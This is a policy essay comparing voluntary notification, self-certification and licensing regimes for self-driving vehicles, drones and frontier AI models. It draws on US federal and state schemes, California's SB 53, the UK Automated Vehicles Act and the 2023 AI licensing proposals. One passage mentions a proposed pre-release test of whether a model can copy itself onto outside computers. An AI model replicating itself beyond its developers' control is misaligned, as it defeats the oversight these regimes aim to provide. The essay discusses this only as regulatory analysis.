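# Voluntary Registration versus Mandatory Licensing for Self-Driving Vehicles, Drones and Frontier AI Models

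## What registration, self-certification and licensing each require

Registration and licensing are two ways for a government to oversee self-driving vehicles, drones and frontier AI models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Under registration, a company tells the government what it is putting into use, either voluntarily or because the law requires it. Under licensing, the company needs an official's approval first. Governments have tried both since the mid-2010s, along with several arrangements in between.

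Under the least strict arrangement, a company only has to obey ordinary law. Under voluntary notification, it may tell the government or the public about a deployment, but it breaks no law if it doesn't. Compulsory registration legally requires the company to report the deployment, but the government still cannot refuse the deployment. Self-certification requires the company to sign a statement that it meets set requirements, which officials accept without first carrying out a technical review. A licence, which some laws call a permit or an authorisation, is prior permission that a regulator can refuse, limit or withdraw.

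### The American agencies and their powers

In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a federal agency, sets vehicle safety standards, investigates defects and can force a recall. The states handle driver licensing, traffic law and insurance, but federal law limits their freedom to set their own vehicle standards, as the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026) explains. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against the federal standards, so NHTSA does not approve a new model before it goes on sale.

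NHTSA can refuse a vehicle mainly when it fails to meet a standard. A robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals may need an exemption, which covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year per manufacturer. By June 2026 NHTSA had granted one exemption of this kind and was reviewing one other company's petition. Most driverless cars keep their manual controls and don't need an exemption.

State regulators therefore have the main control over whether robotaxis can operate. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can refuse a deployment. Robotaxi companies there must also meet the state Public Utilities Commission's separate requirements, which the DMV's 2026 rules did not change, according to Inside Global Tech. The Texas DMV can withdraw an authorisation but has almost no power to refuse one.

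The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs the national airspace, regulates drones. It cannot reject an owner's registration because the drone looks unsafe. Flights outside its standard rules, or in controlled airspace near an airport, need its permission, which it can refuse.

Frontier AI has no close equivalent of either agency. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models before release under agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by a Washington think tank. The agreements give the government access to the models but are not licences to release them.

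### One robotaxi company under five regimes

An imaginary company, Larkspur, has built an automated driving system (hardware and software that performs the whole driving task, at least under set conditions). It wants to run 100 driverless taxis in one city.

With no duty to report, Larkspur files nothing and starts when it likes, without anyone checking beforehand. The police can still ticket its cars, injured people can sue, and NHTSA can investigate. Texas used to have a system close to this. Its old law set conditions for driverless cars, such as insurance and a recording device, and let owners identify a vehicle to the state as automated but didn't require them to. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, the 2025 act that created the state's present system, removed that clause.

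Under voluntary notification, Larkspur might write a safety self-assessment, a public document describing how it handles risk. NHTSA has invited these since 2017 and links to them from its *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* page, with a notice that a listing is not federal endorsement or approval. Larkspur can start before it publishes, or never publish, without penalty. If it lies in the assessment, it breaks no rule of the scheme, though it might still violate general laws against deceiving customers or investors.

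Compulsory registration is harder to illustrate with real robotaxis. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes that happen within 30 seconds of automated driving being in use, but the requirement does not cover deployments. Suppose a state copied the drone registry. Larkspur would send in its name, its address and a list of its cars, receive a number, and start the same day. A clerk would check that the form was complete. Failing to file, or filing false information, would be an offence. But officials could not use the register to keep cars they thought dangerous off the road.

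Texas uses self-certification. Larkspur gives its contact details and vehicle descriptions, and acknowledges in writing that each car can obey traffic law, has a recording device, complies with federal law, carries insurance, and can bring itself to a safe stop if the system fails. It also certifies that it has given the state police a plan for emergency crews. According to the Texas DMV's guide, *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, there is no fee and the authorisation never expires. Officials check that the application meets the filing rules and must approve it if it does. Larkspur can start once it has its authorisation number. If it carries paying passengers without one, it commits a misdemeanour, and each day counts as a separate offence.

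The Texas DMV can suspend Larkspur at once for failing to update its paperwork, but the act does not list a false acknowledgement as a ground for suspension, so a prosecutor would probably have to use the general law on false statements to government. To suspend on safety grounds, the department must find that a car is in unsafe condition and that its operation has caused, or is likely to cause, serious bodily injury. It must then give Larkspur time to fix the problem, and Larkspur itself certifies the fix.

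In California Larkspur needs a licence, and the wait is much longer. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), it must test for 50,000 miles with a safety driver, then for another 50,000 without one. Its application includes crash reports, records of hard braking and of cars that became stuck, and a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for its stated use. Under the DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the rules, the department has 30 business days just to tell Larkspur whether the application is incomplete. The department can refuse the licence if it finds an unreasonable risk of death or injury, and Larkspur can then demand a hearing.

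Larkspur cannot lawfully deploy without filing for a permit, and the permit limits what it can do. It must apply again before it enters a new area or raises its top speed by more than 15 miles per hour, and the DMV can cut its fleet, hours or territory. Larkspur signs its plans and reports under penalty of perjury. If it submits misleading information, the DMV can suspend the permit after 30 days' notice, or immediately if the company has misrepresented the safety of its driving system.

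Licensing moves the decision to the government, but Larkspur still produces most of the evidence. The company drives the test miles and prepares the safety case itself, though the DMV may ask for more data and consult outside experts.

### Where the real schemes fall

The table classifies seven schemes by what officials can do, whatever the scheme's name.

| Scheme | What the company or owner provides | Can the government refuse? | Type |
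|---|---|---|---|
| US federal self-assessments for automated driving | A public account of its safety measures, if it chooses | No | Voluntary notification |
| AI companies' 2023 commitments to the White House | Promises to test models before release and publish their limitations | No | Voluntary notification |
| US drone registration | Owner's identity and details of the drone | Not on safety grounds | Compulsory registration |
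| California's SB 53, for frontier AI | A safety framework, a report on each new model, incident reports | No | Compulsory registration |
| Texas's authorisations for driverless vehicles | Written statements that its vehicles meet the requirements | Only if the application falls short of the filing rules | Self-certification |
| China's filing system for generative AI | A security assessment and details of the service | Yes, in practice | Licence |
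| California's permits for self-driving vehicles | Test mileage, incident data and a safety case | Yes | Licence |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) belongs in the registration group because no official has to approve a model before its release, but it fits a little loosely because it creates no central register of models. A frontier developer must publish a report on its own website before or when it releases a new model, and must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The largest developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from these large developers, including for materially false statements, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

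A scheme's name does not reliably show what it requires. Under the rules in both Texas and California, officials "shall approve" an application once it meets the conditions, but the conditions differ. Texas requires the paperwork to be in order, while California also requires testing that satisfies the department that the vehicles pose no unreasonable risk. A Texas "authorisation" is therefore a self-certification. China's "filing" is closer to a licence, because regulators there can hold back a public service.

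The word "voluntary" can also mislead. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). The order gave officials no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). But CSIS notes that on 12 June the government used export controls to bar non-US citizens from two models, Mythos and Fable. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that officials had begun deciding which organisations could use the newest models. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve companies' releases.

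In late July, Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, still listed whether the scheme was truly voluntary as an open question. By October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, was calling it "de facto" licensing, although the administration had not yet published the framework. The term fits a formally voluntary arrangement in which companies wait for government approval because they expect a penalty otherwise. Whether it fits this framework depends on how the companies behave, which can't be determined from the wording of the order.

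### How to measure a regime

The participation rate is the share of eligible companies that join a voluntary scheme. The compliance rate is the share of companies under a duty or commitment who fulfil it. A company that never joins a voluntary scheme lowers the participation rate but doesn't affect the compliance rate, because it made no commitment.

Both rates depend heavily on the denominator, the group that the analyst divides by. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 companies in some country are developing automated driving. Twenty of them test on public roads, and five of those twenty carry paying passengers. Ten companies publish a voluntary safety report: four that carry passengers, four that only test on public roads, and two that have never left a private track. Participation is then:

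- 10 out of 50, or 20%, of all developers
- 8 out of 20, or 40%, of companies on public roads
- 4 out of 5, or 80%, of companies carrying passengers

All three figures are correct, so a supporter and a critic of the scheme could each cite a different one truthfully. Counting companies can also mislead because fleets differ in size. If the one passenger company that stayed out owns 900 of the country's 1,000 robotaxis, the reports cover only 10% of them. The numerator also depends on whether it includes companies whose filings are no longer public. The Congressional Research Service counts 35 companies that have ever filed a federal self-assessment, but only 26 whose documents were still public in July 2026.

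If the ten companies also promised to update their reports every year and six did, compliance would be 60%, but only 12% of all developers would have a current report. If a law bound all 20 companies on public roads and 15 filed, compliance would be 75%. That looks only modestly better than 60%, but the law would have produced 15 current reports, compared with six from the promise.

With compulsory schemes, often nobody knows how many people the duty covers. A drone register counts only the owners who registered. If 100,000 owners register, and estimates of the true number of owners run from 125,000 to 400,000, compliance could be anywhere from 25% to 80%. Frontier AI has a similar problem. SB 53 covers models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, a quantity outsiders cannot easily check. The California Legislature seems to have anticipated this, because it told the state's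 Department of Technology to consider, when recommending changes to the definitions, whether anyone other than the developer could verify who is covered.

Incident reports are even harder to verify, because a developer that had no incidents and one that hid three both file nothing. Only an independent source, such as a whistleblower or a police record, can show which one complied.

A high filing rate is worth little if the filings are bad, so a regime also needs judging on the quality of its information. There are five tests:

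1. Are the reports complete? SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow.
2. Are they accurate? A signature under penalty of perjury makes lying more costly. It does not detect a lie.
3. Are they timely? SB 53 allows 15 days for reporting a critical safety incident, and 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
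4. Are they comparable between companies? The California DMV requires mileage and crash data in a standard template, while authors of federal self-assessments choose their own format. California's legislators cited inconsistent voluntary reporting as a reason for SB 53.
5. Are they useful for judging safety? Reports can pass the other four tests and fail here. The contact details and vehicle descriptions in a Texas application may be complete, accurate, prompt and uniform, and an official could read every one of them without learning whether the car will stop for a child.

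## The case for voluntary notification

Supporters of voluntary schemes usually begin by arguing that developers understand a new technology far better than any regulator does, so a rule written at that stage is likely to lock in the wrong requirements. American brake rules show how this can happen. Since 1995 the federal standard for cars has required a foot pedal, which made sense when every car had a driver. In a driverless car the pedal is useless, and a passenger who pressed it could interfere with the driving system. NHTSA did not propose dropping the requirement for such cars until June 2026, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

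There are also practical arguments for voluntary notification. A voluntary scheme needs no new statute, so it can start at once. Companies may disclose more when nobody can use their reports against them. Permit requirements also tend to favour large established firms, which can pay for lawyers and wait for approval.

### NHTSA's 2017 guidance

NHTSA made much of this case in NHTSA's *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, the 2017 guidance behind the safety self-assessments. It argued that "no single standard exists" for judging how a company handles a given safety problem, so each company should be free to find its own method. Instead of setting a pass mark, NHTSA listed 12 subjects for companies to think about:

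- the company's overall process for designing a safe system
- the roads, speeds and weather the system can handle
- how it detects and responds to other road users and hazards
- how it reaches a safe state when something fails
- how the company tests all this
- how the vehicle communicates with the people in and around it
- cybersecurity
- protection of occupants in a crash
- what the vehicle does after a crash
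- data recording
- training for customers and staff
- compliance with traffic and other laws

For each subject, NHTSA suggested that the company state either that it had considered the matter or that the matter did not apply.

The list was shorter than the one in NHTSA's 2016 policy. *NHTSA Releases Improved Federal Automated Driving System Guidance*, a response from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, praised the agency for dropping privacy, ethics, and registration and certification. The group argued that the government should not ask companies to follow an ethical framework for automated driving when nobody agreed on the right one.

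NHTSA encouraged companies to use the guidance from the day it was published. Binding rules have taken much longer. According to the Congressional Research Service, by July 2026 NHTSA had finished one of the automated-vehicle rulemakings it has worked on since 2018. Congress has been no faster. The House passed the SELF DRIVE Act in 2017, but the Senate never did, and later versions have not become law either. Still, this argument about speed is stronger against a new licensing law than against compulsory reporting, because NHTSA's 2021 crash-reporting order relied on powers it already had.

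NHTSA told states not to reserve testing for carmakers, because no data suggested that experience in building cars made a company better at testing automated ones. Congress had already given established carmakers a similar preference in federal law. A 2015 act lets companies use public roads to test vehicles that don't meet federal standards, but only if they were already making and distributing certified vehicles in the United States when the act passed. NHTSA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025), a proposal for a more ambitious voluntary scheme, describes this provision.

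Delay also leads to avoidable crashes if automated cars are safer than human drivers. Elaine Chao, then the transportation secretary, wrote in the 2017 guidance that human error was the major factor in 94% of fatal crashes. But replacing human drivers saves lives only if automated systems make fewer serious mistakes, and in 2025 NHTSA still described the technology's potential as "largely unproven."

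NHTSA advised states to license the companies and their test operators and to register the vehicles. But it urged them not to make its 12-subject guidance a legal requirement, since conflicting state laws could delay deployment. It also pointed to its recall power, which still applied to a company that published nothing, or published something worthless, so the voluntary guidance was backed by a compulsory system. Frontier AI has no comparable compulsory system, so the argument is somewhat weaker there.

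NHTSA had to defend the scheme's design again during a renewal process that opened for comment in October 2024. Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal crash investigator, wanted NHTSA to make the self-assessments compulsory and judge whether they were adequate. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group, wanted companies to explain how they would publish crash and mileage data. NHTSA replied in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* that the 2017 policy made the assessments voluntary and that no revision was under way, but it did not explain why that policy was still the right one seven years later.

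The better argument for voluntary notification was that nobody had yet agreed how to measure the safety of an automated car. That argument holds only until regulators agree on a measure. *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (NHTSA, 2026) reports that NHTSA began work on binding performance requirements in March 2026, and that the United States voted for a United Nations regulation on automated driving in June. NHTSA also plans to replace the 2017 guidance chapter by chapter.

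### The argument for frontier AI

AI models change faster than cars, which makes the argument from ignorance stronger. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, expects a capability that is expensive today to cost about a tenth as much within a year. A law that applies above a fixed threshold will therefore cover more and more models that are no longer at the frontier, including some from small firms that may be unable to comply. Such a law can also miss frontier models. Several thresholds were set before "reasoning" models, which gain much of their ability from extra training after the main training run, and would not have covered them.

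AI developers update their models almost weekly. If each model needed a permit, someone would have to decide when an updated model became a new one.

Ball proposes a voluntary scheme that would regulate companies rather than models. Private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, would certify developers that met a heightened standard of care. Certified developers would receive protection from some lawsuits over what customers did with their models. Several bodies would compete, with safeguards to stop them from lowering their standards to attract developers. The scheme would leave out self-driving cars and drones, which Ball tentatively thinks existing law handles reasonably well.

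This is more demanding than notification, since someone outside the company checks its work. The criticism of thresholds doesn't by itself show that a scheme should be voluntary, because a legislature could take the same advice and license companies. Ball separately objects that a central regulator would adapt too slowly and be a poor choice politically.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has long opposed occupational licensing, arguing that permits protect the people who already hold them. In October 2026 it welcomed a voluntary approach to AI. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called the White House's accord with leading AI companies "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation, but one that left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

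### AV STEP

NHTSA proposed the most developed voluntary design, AV STEP, in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Covington's *NHTSA Proposes New Autonomous Vehicle Program* (2025), a law firm's briefing, ranked it among the agency's most significant actions on autonomous vehicles. Carmakers, driving-system developers, fleet operators and the firms that fit the systems into vehicles could apply. Step 1 was generally for vehicles with trained staff ready to take over, and Step 2 for vehicles without them.

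An applicant would have to tell NHTSA where its vehicles would run, how they would obey traffic law, what they would do when the system failed and how the company managed its data. An independent assessor would examine the applicant's safety case. NHTSA would then set terms specific to that company, which would have to report regularly and after certain events. NHTSA planned to publish much of this material because even basic facts, such as how many automated vehicles were on public roads, were hard to find more than seven years after the self-assessments began.

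In return, a company whose vehicles broke a federal standard, for example by having no brake pedal, could seek an exemption through a process designed for automated vehicles. Companies whose vehicles already met the standards would gain little beyond a chance to demonstrate their commitment to safety. NHTSA stated that admission would not guarantee that a vehicle was safe.

Suppose Larkspur, the imaginary robotaxi company, runs cars with ordinary controls and so needs no exemption. If it joined AV STEP, it would have to pay for an independent assessment and report to federal regulators every quarter, and it would still need its California permit.

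The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025), a trade group for carmakers and their suppliers, made the same comparison in its comments on the proposal, and predicted that the reporting burden would outweigh the benefit for most potential applicants. It objected to having to list every zip code in which a vehicle operated, and to reporting traffic violations for which the police had issued no ticket. It wanted confidentiality for sensor details, deadlines for NHTSA's decisions, and exemption from state rules for companies that joined. It also wanted carmakers to certify their own safety cases, which would have removed the outside check.

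NHTSA withdrew the proposal on 26 June 2026. Its withdrawal notice cited the comments, a re-evaluation of the plan and progress on other projects. According to Crowell & Moring, the agency had wanted to oversee a substantial share of automated driving and concluded that few companies would take part. Commenters disagreed about the independent assessors and about how the programme should fit with state rules. The National Safety Council, a safety charity, had argued for making the programme mandatory.

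NHTSA had given companies even less reason to join AV STEP. In April 2025 it made American-built vehicles eligible for an existing exemption programme for research and demonstrations, and in June it announced a faster route to exemptions for commercial use. Companies could then seek an exemption without taking on AV STEP's reporting duties.

### Protection from penalties

Aviation has a voluntary reporting scheme that people do use. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a Virginia mountain while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake a few weeks earlier, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots. The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over them, took over collecting the reports.

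The result was the Aviation Safety Reporting System. A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic who sees or makes a mistake sends NASA a report. NASA's analysts can call back with questions. They then remove the identifying details and return the part of the form that bears the sender's name, stamped with the date. If the FAA later finds that the sender broke a rule, that stamped slip can prevent a fine or suspension, provided that:

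- the violation was inadvertent
- it involved no accident or crime, and no lack of competence
- the FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years
- the person filed within 10 days of the violation, or of learning about it

The finding still goes on the person's record, and the FAA can use reports about accidents and crimes. Even so, NASA has received more than two million reports. Because reporting is voluntary, the reports can't be used to measure how often a given mistake happens, but they can reveal a hazard before it kills anyone.

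This system works because the body that receives the reports can't punish the sender, the protection follows known rules, and the sender would otherwise risk a real penalty. I think the last condition matters most for the argument about licensing. Pilots value the protection because the FAA can take away their licences, and airlines must still report accidents. The system is therefore good evidence for adding voluntary reports to a licensing regime, but much weaker evidence for replacing licensing with them.

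NHTSA's self-assessments meet none of these conditions. They are public documents, and NHTSA offers no assurance of confidentiality. AV STEP would have sent sensitive data to the same agency that orders recalls. Copying NASA's method would also be difficult, because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of robotaxi operators and frontier AI developers. If only one company runs driverless taxis in a city, deleting its name from a report about a crash there does very little to conceal its identity.

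### The companies that stay out

Companies with bad safety records have the least reason to publish them, so a voluntary scheme could attract the careful companies and miss the ones officials most need to hear from. Fewer than half of the companies NHTSA considered eligible ever published a self-assessment, though not publishing one does not prove that a company had something to hide.

Supporters reply that companies hurt themselves by staying silent. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom explained why in 1981. Suppose four companies have 1, 2, 3 and 4 crashes per million miles, and customers know only the average, 2.5. The two safest companies gain by publishing their figures. Customers now know that the two silent companies average 3.5, so the company with 3 crashes gains by publishing as well. Customers can then infer that the one company still silent has the worst record.

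Voluntary disclosure works if the figures are true and comparable, publishing them takes little effort, and customers notice which companies have published nothing. The effort is probably small for a company developing a driverless car, since NHTSA estimates that a self-assessment takes about 600 hours of work. But the self-assessments are neither uniform nor checked, so a careless company can publish a reassuring brochure and look much like a careful one.

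Some of the pressure on companies to publish self-assessments comes from licensing. According to NHTSA, states that require permits read a company's self-assessment before issuing it a permit.

Insurers can put more pressure on a company than customers can, since they can refuse cover or charge more until it hands over its crash data. But the public may never see the data an insurer collects. A rich company also may not need an insurer. In its 2017 advice to states, NHTSA treated self-insurance as acceptable proof that a company could pay claims.

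The risk of lawsuits gives companies a reason to publish safety information but also to leave out anything open to dispute. A company that can show it followed recognised safety practice is better placed to defend itself after a crash, but an injured person's lawyer can quote a safety statement that turned out to be false. Ball would partly address this by protecting certified AI developers from some legal claims. That protection would need a statute, so the scheme could not start at once.

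## The case for mandatory licensing

The case for licensing starts with harms that nobody can undo. NHTSA can force a recall of a faulty automated car, but by then the fault may have killed someone. Some AI models can't be recalled once copies spread, and fining the developer doesn't get them back. In February 2023 Meta let approved researchers download LLaMA, a language model. Within a week users had posted its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on several websites. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) cites this as an example of how fast a model can spread, and warns that dangerous abilities could quickly reach criminals and hostile governments. The developer might not know about those abilities, because some appear unexpectedly in training and users discover others after release.

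Licensing also puts the burden of proof on the company. Suppose the cars of Larkspur, the imaginary robotaxi company, brake late in heavy rain, and nobody yet knows how often. Under compulsory registration, the cars keep running until officials gather enough evidence to stop them, whereas under licensing they stay in the depot until Larkspur shows that they are safe enough. Larkspur holds the test data, so it can usually determine whether they are safe enough sooner than a regulator can.

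The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made the same argument about AI to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing. He wanted developers to make a safety case to qualified outside scientists before wide release and explain why the benefits outweighed the harms, much as drug companies must satisfy the Food and Drug Administration.

A licensing requirement binds every company that wants to operate. Sexton (2026) argues in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the centrist think tank Third Way, that an AI company can walk away from review at any time under a voluntary scheme. Licensing also simplifies enforcement, because officials can act against an unlicensed robotaxi carrying passengers without proving that it is dangerous. Sexton adds that the United States already vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public. The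 comparison is fair for medicines and nuclear plants, but American carmakers certify their own vehicles.

A licensing regulator can also revoke a company's license. A large AI developer could easily pay SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, but losing the right to sell its main model could ruin it. Revocation works on robotaxis and on models that run on the developer's own servers. It does almost nothing about weights that people have already downloaded, so for models with downloadable weights, the licensing decision before release matters most.

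Prior review delays the use of safe models even when it works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator delays 20 models by a month each and stops one that would have caused a disaster. The review is worthwhile only if the disaster would have done more harm than the loss of those 20 months of use. It plausibly would have for a model that could help someone design a pathogen, but not for one that gives mediocre legal advice, which is why most proposals confine licensing to a few very capable models. Robotaxis are a harder case because delaying them may itself lead to deaths.

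Reviewers will also miss things that millions of users later find. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, expected many models to show new abilities and weaknesses after passing their tests and suggested making continued monitoring a condition of the licence.

### The AI proposals of 2023

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the best-known request for AI licensing at the hearing where Marcus testified. Altman wanted a new agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and to withdraw the licence if the developer broke safety standards. A model would also have to pass specific tests before release, including one to check whether it could copy itself onto outside computers, and independent experts would audit the results. The word "effort" left open whether the licence would cover a company or a single model.

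Altman said the agency could set its threshold by computing power, which would be easier, or by what a model could do, which would be more accurate. He gave the example of a model that could help create new biological agents. He did not think the models of 2023 needed licences. Christina Montgomery of IBM, another witness, opposed a new agency and preferred rules for specific high-risk uses, though she accepted that some tools might need a licence.

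Senator Lindsey Graham asked Altman why he was so willing to have an agency. Altman cited the technology's risks, but an established company can also afford a licence more easily than a newcomer can. To protect newcomers, Altman proposed exempting small companies, open-source projects and individual researchers. But a newcomer would need a licence just as it began to compete with OpenAI. Anderljung and colleagues accepted that regulation can strengthen incumbents. They suggested subsidising smaller firms' compliance costs, rotating officials between roles, and making officials wait before joining a company they had regulated.

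Their paper, published in July 2023, distinguished a licence to release a model widely from a licence to develop one. To get a release licence, a developer would have to show that the model met safety standards. To get a development licence, it might have to protect the model from theft and assess the risks before a training run. They thought a release licence alone might come too late, because thieves can steal an unreleased model and companies use models internally before releasing them. Licensing at this stage has precedents, such as the special certificate that experimental aircraft need before test flights in the United States. But they considered licensing justified only where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches seemed inadequate. They also wanted governments to invest in expert staff and better tests.

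In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed licensing AI developers. Their framework, published by Blumenthal's office, would require developers to register with an independent oversight body. To hold a licence, a developer would need programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. The senators gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, as an example of what licensing should cover, although Altman had told their subcommittee less than four months earlier that current models didn't need it. They also wanted it to cover models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. The oversight body's staff would face strict conflict-of-interest rules.

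The framework did not specify whether a licensed company would need new approval for each model. The Center for AI Policy, which supported the framework, described it in *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* as issuing licences for models like GPT-4. Smith, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, later set out a version that also covered hardware. Under this version, Microsoft would need a licence for a data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to release it.

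Congress enacted none of these proposals, and OpenAI's position changed. Fortune (2025) reported that by May 2025 Altman was urging senators to keep doing what had already worked. Khan (2026) writes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law would require evaluation before release but would not let the evaluator block a model.

### What advocates ask for in 2026

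The argument revived after the White House began restricting particular models without a licensing statute. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, regards those restrictions as de facto licensing and wants clear rules instead. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, it sets six minimum conditions for any federal law:

1. Developers don't set the safety standards alone.
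2. The standards are mandatory, and the government has the final say over them and penalises violations.
3. Frontier models pass a substantive evaluation before they reach the public, and evaluation continues afterwards.
4. A defined procedure allows the government to prohibit, restrict or pause deployment in the most serious cases.
5. Independent examiners check that developers meet the standards. The government does this work at first, and approved private firms may take on some of it later.
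6. The law overrides state AI laws only narrowly, and only if it meets the other conditions.

The group's detailed plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), does not propose a licence in the strict sense, because developers would not have to apply for permission to release a model. Government examiners would test models and inspect each developer's safety practices, as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. If a developer and the government disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, development or deployment would stop until they resolved the dispute. Uncertainty would therefore delay the developer, much as it would under a licence.

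The plan covers developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with at least 10^26 computing operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The spending requirement partly addresses Ball's objection that falling costs will push small firms over a fixed computing threshold. But it would also exempt a company that trained a dangerous model cheaply. In a letter to the White House in May 2026, the group recommended selecting developers for review rather than models, because a system's abilities now also depend on the software around the model and the computing power it uses. This would make it less important to decide when an updated model counts as a new one.

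Sexton wants something closer to a true licence, which would keep a model that fails its review from reaching the public. The reviewer could be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that already tests models by agreement, or a private auditor licensed by the government. The main bills in Congress don't go that far. The draft Great American AI Act relies on private audits and gives no agency a veto over releases, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. The FRONTIER Act, from the same two sponsors, would license the auditors, according to King, of the Foundation for American Innovation. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could then suspend the model. Sexton objects that neither bill requires anyone to decide, before a model is released, whether to block it.

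Any of these systems would need expert staff. The federal testing centre has a budget of $15 million, and Sexton wants at least $100 million a year. Americans for Responsible Innovation suggests using the special pay and hiring powers of a national laboratory. It expects that there will eventually be enough work to require private auditors. To keep them independent, developers would pay fees into a fund that the regulator runs, and no auditor could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. Congress could provide the money in one budget, but recruiting people whom AI companies also want would take longer. Until then, an understaffed licensing office would probably delay safe models or approve ones it didn't understand.

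The First Amendment poses another problem for AI licensing in the United States, because courts have treated computer code as speech and are suspicious of rules that require official permission before someone speaks. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel ruled that the government could not require a licence before a mathematician published encryption source code. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before a final decision. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. Neither case concerned an AI model. A court might treat model weights differently because people can't read them, or regard paid access to a model as an ordinary commercial service.

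Even where the First Amendment applies, it allows some forms of prior approval. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to act quickly, go to court and carry the burden of proof. Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed an emergency power with similar safeguards. An order to halt a model would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would require substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. This power would probably survive a legal challenge better than an open-ended veto. But it puts the burden of proof back on the government, so it loses one of the main attractions of a licence.

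### The UK's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates a full licensing system for self-driving vehicles. The transport secretary can authorise a single vehicle or a whole type, but only if it can drive itself safely and legally without anyone watching the road ready to intervene. "Legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. Officials must judge safety with particular regard to a published statement of principles, which must aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and for roads to be safer overall. That is a higher standard than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or texting. The assessment also depends on place and conditions, so a car could pass for motorways but fail for city centres.

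Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company or person with general responsibility for keeping the vehicle up to the required standard. The entity must be competent, financially sound and of good repute. For journeys with nobody in charge inside the vehicle, the government can also require a licensed operator to detect and deal with problems. When a car is driving itself, a person at the controls who is ready to take over generally commits no offence through the way it drives.

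In Britain, Larkspur would therefore need an authorisation for its cars, an entity responsible for them and probably an operator's licence. The government could suspend the authorisation over a single traffic infraction, or while it investigated a suspected one. The threshold for suspension is far higher in Texas. If Larkspur gave false safety information or withheld required information, the maximum sentence would be five years in prison, or 14 if the hidden risk led to a death or serious injury. Senior managers who consented to the original offence would also be guilty of it. An accused company could defend itself by proving it had taken all reasonable precautions.

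Most of this system does not yet operate. The part of the act that contains it was still not in force on 11 June 2026, and CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* puts full implementation in the second half of 2027, more than three years after the act passed. Permits for automated passenger services, which give services resembling taxis and buses a legal basis, have been available since 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026*.

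The delay is relevant to the objection that nobody has agreed how to test for safety. Parliament set the standard in general terms and barred the government from authorising any vehicle, however good, until both Houses approve the detailed principles. The government was still consulting on those principles in June 2026, according to an article by Lewis Silkin (2026).

Lawmakers would face the same choice with frontier AI, but the science of testing is weaker. Smith described AI evaluation in 2024 as "very much in its infancy." That is a reason to postpone licensing until the tests improve if new models are usually harmless, but if one of them could cause a catastrophe, it is a reason to hold back a model whose developer can't show that it is safe.

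## The case for compulsory registration without prior approval

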